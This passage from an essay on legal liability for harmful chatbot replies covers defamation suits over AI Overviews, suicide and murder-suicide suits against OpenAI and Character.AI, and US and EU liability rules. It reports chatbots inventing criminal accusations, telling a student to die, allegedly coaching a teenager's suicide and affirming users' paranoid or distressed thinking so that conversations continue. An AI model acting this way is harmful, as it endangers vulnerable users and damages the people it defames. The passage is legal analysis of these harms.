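Newer cases have several of these features. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. One had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls this a considerably stronger case than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to be a private business with evidence of actual losses. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the accusation, and the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google had been careless.

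If that figure is accurate, one false statement about one company cost far more than the $10 million repair in the Hand example. An accusation that is rare across all Google searches can still damage the company by appearing often to the few thousand people who are thinking of buying solar panels from it.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and they settled within four months. He then sued Google. He lists 22 statements its AI made between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg, and says he had sent Google's legal department two written complaints before any of them. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams 2026). She explained that a complaint in Delaware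 survives if success is merely possible, and that she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true. She distinguished Walters's case because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and because Starbuck says he warned Google and it did nothing.

He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but that figure came from Google's AI. It is probably made up too, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations. Google could supply a better figure by searching its records for replies about him.

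Four of the 22 statements repeated the false claim about January 6, but most of the others differed from one another. If notice covered only the exact accusation in a complaint, a developer whose model invented a new crime every day would never have notice of the next one. Judging foreseeability by type is more sensible, because a company that learns its model keeps falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes should expect it to accuse him of new ones. Adams didn't have to settle this, because neither side had shown her the complaints, and they might have named all 22 statements.

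In Illinois, James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint alleges false statements as late as that month, long after he says he notified Google. A Munich court has ruled against Google in a similar dispute, in which AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to fraud. Google hadn't corrected the statements after receiving a formal demand, according to ASIS International (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026.

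Notice matters here because it changes both sides of Hand's comparison. Once someone complains, the developer knows whom to check and no longer has to search statements about millions of people for false ones. If each false reply does $1,000 of damage to the journalist whom a model calls a fraudster in one reply out of five, the expected loss is $200 per query about him. Blocking those replies for a while would cost almost nothing by comparison.

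### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI has made the foreseeability argument more directly in a case about violence. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to throw out the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. A survivor filed a second federal suit in August 2026, which Sutton (2026) describes in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

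OpenAI's argument may well be right about this gunman, depending on what he wrote. It would be much weaker as a claim about all users, since any company with over a billion users should expect a few to be planning violence. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime, but they make exceptions when the danger was foreseeable and the defendant was able to act. The most important questions are therefore which warning signs appeared in the gunman's conversations and what OpenAI could reasonably have done about them.

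The burden of acting on signs of danger depends heavily on the response. Suppose one user in ten million is planning a shooting, which would be 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 108 dangerous people and 120,000 harmless ones. Reporting all of them to the police would produce more than a thousand wrong reports for each correct one, and would expose many novelists and worried parents to investigation. Having staff read the flagged conversations would take 20,000 hours a week at ten minutes each, or about 500 full-time employees. That is expensive but affordable for OpenAI, and probably reasonable if it prevented even a few shootings a year. Making the model more guarded in flagged conversations would be the least burdensome response, so failing to do it would be the hardest to justify.

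### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties before any injury occurs, whereas negligence suits come after one. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much like the right-hand side of Hand's formula. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, keep updating their analysis with what they learn after release, and test each system against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A provider that follows these rules will have estimated its system's failure rates, so it will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know the system could fail.

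Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it is popular, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk takes account of a model's reach and harm that can spread at scale, so a provider can't meet these duties by showing that a single query is unlikely to cause harm. One abusive message to a student is very unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk, but a fault that led a model to encourage suicide among thousands of users might.

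For high-risk systems, the Act may be stricter than Hand's formula. Providers must design these systems to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Hand's formula would not require a company with only a billion queries to make a $10 million repair that prevents $1 million of harm. If the company's system is high-risk, the Act might require it to make that repair or show that the risk is acceptable without it.

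## Liability without fault and the duty to warn of rare harm

Suppose a developer proves all four premises of the dilution argument: the output occurred by chance, the odds were tiny, nobody could have foreseen it, and the developer took every reasonable precaution. Someone has still been hurt, and someone has to bear the cost of the treatment, the lost wages or the funeral. Under negligence law, the victim bears that cost unless the defendant was careless. American product liability law sometimes makes the seller pay even if the seller was not careless, so a developer could owe money without being to blame.

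### The exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and cut deep into her hand. She couldn't show what the bottling company had done wrong, but a majority of the California Supreme Court upheld her jury verdict in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). The majority held that the jury could infer carelessness because sound bottles don't ordinarily explode and the company controlled the filling and inspection.

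Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought liability shouldn't depend on whether the manufacturer had been careless. He argued that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. The manufacturer can also guard against hazards that the public can't, and an injured customer is in no position to investigate a factory. He thought this held however rare or haphazard the injuries were, because "the risk of their occurrence is a constant risk and a general one". In the terms of the dilution argument, he judged the manufacturer by np rather than p.

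The testing evidence supports Traynor. The bottle maker took about one bottle in 600 and subjected it to at least nine times the normal pressure, and a witness called the tests "pretty near" infallible. Sampling will find a faulty mold, but a flaw in a single bottle has a 599 in 600 chance of going untested. Under Traynor's rule, a court doesn't have to decide whether the company should have tested more.

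Spreading the cost across many users also makes each person's share small. In the Hand formula example, about 1,100 ChatGPT users would lose $1 million each in a year. Those losses would ruin many of them, but divided among the 700 million people who were using ChatGPT in 2025, they come to about $1.56 per person.

Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* helped bring about the wide adoption of strict product liability, according to Geistfeld (2003). Many scholars would now apply similar reasoning to AI, because they expect victims to find it too hard to prove negligence or a defect in an opaque system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that these scholars overlook the cost of insurance and that making companies pay for every injury could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Companies pass their liability costs on to customers,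 who may get worse value from this than from insurance they buy themselves. That is a good reason to limit what companies must pay for, but such a limit does little for a victim who has no insurance.

### Three kinds of defect

American law makes manufacturers pay for an injury only if the injured person shows that the product was defective. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, recognizes three kinds of defect.

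| Defect | What the injured person must show | Does reasonable care excuse the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departed from its intended design | No |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Largely |
| Warning | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Largely |

A claim about design or warnings is close to a negligence claim, so the third and fourth premises of the dilution argument still help the developer. They don't help against a claim about a manufacturing defect, because a seller is liable for such a defect "even though all possible care was exercised".

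In the imaginary case of the two sweet factories, we blame only the owner who refused to replace his machine. Under this rule, however, a court would probably make both owners compensate the families, because neither meant to sell a poisoned sweet. If a rare abusive reply were a manufacturing defect, the dilution argument might reduce the developer's blame but not the compensation it owed.

### Is a bad reply a manufacturing defect?

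The answer depends on what we count as the product. If each reply is a separate unit, the message Gemini sent Vidhay Reddy resembles Escola's bottle, since Google intended a helpful answer and nearly every other unit was fine. If the product is the model, nothing went wrong in its production. Every copy has the same internal numbers, or weights, and would give that reply with the same probability. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a manufacturing defect affects one unit or batch, whereas a design defect affects every unit.

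Treating the model as the product seems more natural. A model that occasionally samples an improbable reply is working as built, just as a die isn't faulty because it lands on six three times in a row. A manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy of the weights loaded on a server.

But a court could judge a reply against what the developer intended instead of what it built. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, a Texas case in CALI's chapter, a pickup truck's rear axle came apart and a jury awarded the owner $215,380. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". An abusive reply doesn't deviate from a model's specification if that means its weights, but every abusive reply does if it means the developer's policy on how the model should behave. Google has said that the message to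 Reddy violated its policies.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, thinks the Restatement leads to this second result, and objects to it. An airbag is designed to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so it hasn't malfunctioned if it does that and a passenger still gets hurt. But a filter is designed to achieve a goal, such as blocking harmful content, so it malfunctions whenever harmful content gets through. A developer would then be strictly liable for every failure of its safety measures, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". This would give developers a reason to leave out safety measures, but probably a weaker one than the name suggests, because a developer that left out an affordable filter could face a claim for defective design.

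He would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. By that standard, a student who has heard only that chatbots make mistakes could call Gemini's message a malfunction, since he wouldn't expect to be told to die. His case would be weaker if he had read that about one reply in a billion was abusive.

### What a bad reply is evidence of

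Victims could also use a bad reply as evidence of carelessness, as Escola used the explosion. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes letting victims take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a serious human wrong. He would also extend negligence to emotional and economic injuries caused in this way. His proposal seems to cover a message urging a student to die.

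Careful developers produce abusive replies too, so how strongly one such reply suggests carelessness depends on how much worse the careless developers are. Suppose nine careful developers each produce three abusive replies a day and one careless developer with the same traffic produces 300. The careless one is then responsible for 300 of the 327 replies, so a jury that knew only that a reply was abusive would be right to suspect carelessness 92% of the time. If the careless developer produced only six a day, the jury would be right 18% of the time. Since developers can measure their own rates and victims can't, it makes sense to let the case proceed and have the developer produce its figures.

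### Randomness as a defective design

If a rare harmful reply isn't a manufacturing defect, the victim has to argue that the design is defective. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that choosing a probabilistic text generator for legal research software is a design defect if a feasible alternative never fabricates anything. In April 2026, a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a poor defendant's appeal and refused to pay him after he admitted that one such tool, CoCounsel, had invented quotations and misrepresented cases. Nobody brought its vendor, Thomson Reuters, into the proceedings.

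This argument overstates the role of randomness. Greedy decoding would remove the randomness, but the model could still fabricate quotations. A better alternative for legal research might be to copy quotations word for word from a database, which would work whether or not the rest of the reply was random.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such substitute, since software that could only copy stored text couldn't help Reddy with his homework in the same way. The victim would have to propose a particular filter or change in training and show that it was worth its cost. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly bases liability for defamation by language models on whether the false statement resulted from a defective design. Mark Walters's negligence claim against OpenAI failed partly because he hadn't identified a precaution the company should have taken, and calling the claim product liability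 wouldn't have solved that problem.

### Is a chatbot a product?

None of these categories applies unless the chatbot counts as a product. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually regarded software as a service. By 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Courts have also resisted treating information as a product. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that judges consider whether a book is readable, not whether it is accurate, but raises the question of whether the same test should apply to a chatbot that tailors its words to one person.

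In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her teenage son, Sewell, who had killed himself after long, sometimes sexual conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She blamed the app's design, including its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organization FIRE, criticizes her analysis of this question as cursory.

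Her distinction would make a case like Reddy's difficult. Garcia could complain about features that shaped every conversation, but someone hurt by one abusive message is complaining mainly about its words and would have to trace them to a design choice, such as the lack of a filter on finished replies.

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey would avoid the problem by basing the decision to apply product liability on the purposes of that law, not on whether a thing is tangible. She argues in Lawfare that this would give more consistent results, even for information that language models generate. Legislators could also settle the matter. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products. Tsalidis (2026) describes a model bill by the Future of Life Institute that would treat the most advanced models as products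 and their developers as manufacturers. According to the model bill, developers often use contracts to shift liability onto deployers, who can do little to test the model they are buying.

### One in a million still needed a warning

In March 1963, Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he showed symptoms of polio, which left him paralyzed from the waist down. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had put the risk at less than one case per million doses, with most cases among adults. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that such a small risk couldn't be unreasonable.

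The Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968) rejected this "purely statistical point of view". The court accepted that some risks are too trifling to mention, but it weighed risk against benefit and considered how bad the harm would be. An adult's chance of catching polio naturally that year was about 0.9 in a million, so the vaccine exposed Davis to roughly the same risk as it removed. He might reasonably have refused it, and the court held that he should have had the choice.

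Wyeth's vaccine was properly made, and the court agreed that it belonged to a class of useful products that nobody knows how to make completely safe. The seller of such a product avoids strict liability only if it gives a proper warning. The court declined to make Wyeth pay for every unexpected injury or to require warnings of dangers that nobody yet knew about. It ordered a new trial, at which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's polio. In 1974, another federal appeals court adopted the same reasoning in a similar case, according to LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*.

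For an ordinary chatbot user, the comparison with Davis may favor the developer. Suppose one reply in a billion is abusive and one abusive reply in a thousand causes a serious injury. Someone who sends ten messages a day would then have about a 1 in 274 million chance of serious injury in a year, and would get a year of help from the chatbot in return.

For a suicidal user, the risk could be far higher. OpenAI's published rates are consistent with an unsafe reply to one in 14 messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts. Even if the true figure were one in 14,000, and one in ten of those replies led to a serious injury, each message would carry about seven times the risk of Davis's dose. A developer that knew this would struggle to argue that the risk was too small to warn these users about.

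### Is "can make mistakes" enough?

Many chatbots display a line saying that they can make mistakes. The Ninth Circuit required "full disclosure of the existence and extent of the risk involved", and the line discloses neither for most of the harms at issue here. Readers will take it to mean that the chatbot gets facts wrong, so it may well be an adequate warning about an invented lawsuit, and it helped OpenAI against Walters. But readers wouldn't take it to mean that the chatbot may encourage suicide.

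A company's advertising can also undermine its own warning. Wyeth printed the Surgeon General's findings on a sheet packed with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist running the clinic didn't read it, and Wyeth's advertising assured everyone that the vaccine was safe. Austin Litle and colleagues make a similar point about vendors who know how often their software produces made-up information and still market it as reliable.

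Wyeth had sold the vaccine to a local medical society, which organized the clinics, but the majority held that Wyeth still had to warn patients itself or oblige the society to do so. One judge dissented because he thought telling the society was enough. By analogy, if a developer knows that its model tends to encourage suicide and licenses it to a companionship app, the developer should require the app to warn its users, and not just mention the problem in technical documents.

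A useful notice would describe the few serious harms, who is most at risk and what to do. For example, it might say that the chatbot occasionally encourages self-harm, especially in long conversations with people in distress, and give a crisis line number. A longer notice isn't necessarily better. Listing all 1,300 or so patterns in Transluce's WeirdChat catalog would make the suicide example hard to find among entries such as Russian lifeboat advice and remarks about grout.

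Even that notice would protect some people poorly. Davis could have refused the vaccine, but a user in despair is unlikely to remember a notice from the day he signed up. The journalist whom a chatbot calls a fraudster may never use it, in which case the notice gives him no choice about the risk. A warning is a poor substitute for removing a danger when the developer could do so cheaply.

### Paying without blaming anyone

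Suits like Davis's raised fears that manufacturers would stop making vaccines. In 1986, Congress created a scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for it (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they appear. Someone whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. In return, victims generally have to go through the scheme before they can sue the manufacturer, and they must give up any award if they choose to sue.

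HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that the scheme has paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988. It says that about one person is compensated per million doses, but its figures for 2006 to 2024 (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give a rate of about two per million. The injury rate may be different, because roughly 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

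A similar fund for chatbots would be affordable. In the Hand formula example, a levy of a tenth of a cent per reply would cover the awards. The fund would pay the people who were hurt, unlike the scheme that paid everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance.

Deciding whom to pay would be harder. A chatbot's records can show what it wrote, but there is no table of how soon after a cruel message a suicide must occur for the message to be the likely cause. A fund that paid everyone who received an abusive reply would attract people who regenerated replies until they got one. It would have to pay for injuries instead, which are harder to fake, and check how the user had obtained the reply.

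A flat levy would also give developers little reason to prevent injuries, because a careful developer would pay the same tenth of a cent per reply as a careless one. The levy could instead rise with each developer's injury record, as premiums for workplace injury insurance often do. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation that would replace state injury suits for some AI harms. It would leave financial and legal advice to existing law.

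The case for shielding companies from lawsuits is also weaker for chatbots than for vaccines. Governments urge people to get vaccinated, partly to protect others, and a vaccine shortage could kill many people. Nobody has shown that lawsuits are close to driving chatbots off the market, or that the public would suffer comparably if some chatbots disappeared.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

So far, these cases have produced many allegations but hardly any findings. The *Garcia* ruling decided only which claims could proceed. It allowed the claims about product defects, negligence and failure to warn, and rejected the claim that Character Technologies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company later settled. As a result, no jury decided whether its app was defective.

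More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself and offered to help write his suicide note. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and encouraged him on the morning of his death. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend largely on whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

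Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs over hundreds of hours of conversation. His mother's estate is suing in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI was liable. One of his reasons, which bears on foreseeability, was that OpenAI might have known of the risk that a deluded user would hurt himself but not of the risk that he would hurt someone else.

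The dilution argument is weak in most of these cases because they concern sustained behavior. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a recurring allegation that developers trained their models to keep conversations going by affirming what users say, including when they are in distress. If each harmful reply were an independent one-in-a-billion event, the chance of getting at least two in a conversation of 1,000 replies would be about one in two trillion. If the allegations are true, a user who received dozens was getting what the model tended to say in conversations like his.

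On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. Randomness is largely irrelevant to this charge too, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. If a company knows roughly how many harmful replies to expect and tells parents there is nothing to worry about, it can't defend that statement by pointing to random sampling. These are still allegations, and OpenAI may be able to show that its statements were accurate.

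### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Victims therefore don't have to show whether a rare reply was a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

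The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm, and an abusive reply to a homework question seems to be such a malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

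The Directive covers a narrower range of harm, including death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, but not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Reddy, who was shaken for more than a day, would probably get no compensation, and neither would the journalist who lost work. The preamble also excludes information itself, such as the content of e-books. A developer might argue that a chatbot's reply is information, but the reply comes from software that the Directive covers, so courts will have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

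The most useful provision for a developer is the development-risk defense, which individual countries may restrict. It excuses a company if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to look. The developer could point to the limits of forecasting, especially for behavior that nobody has thought of. That argument might excuse a new kind of harm, but it wouldn't excuse abusive replies in general, which have been public knowledge at least since Gemini's message to Reddy in 2024.

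The defense also depends on what people could discover while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer still controls a chatbot that it runs and updates, so what it could learn from live traffic may soon defeat the defense.
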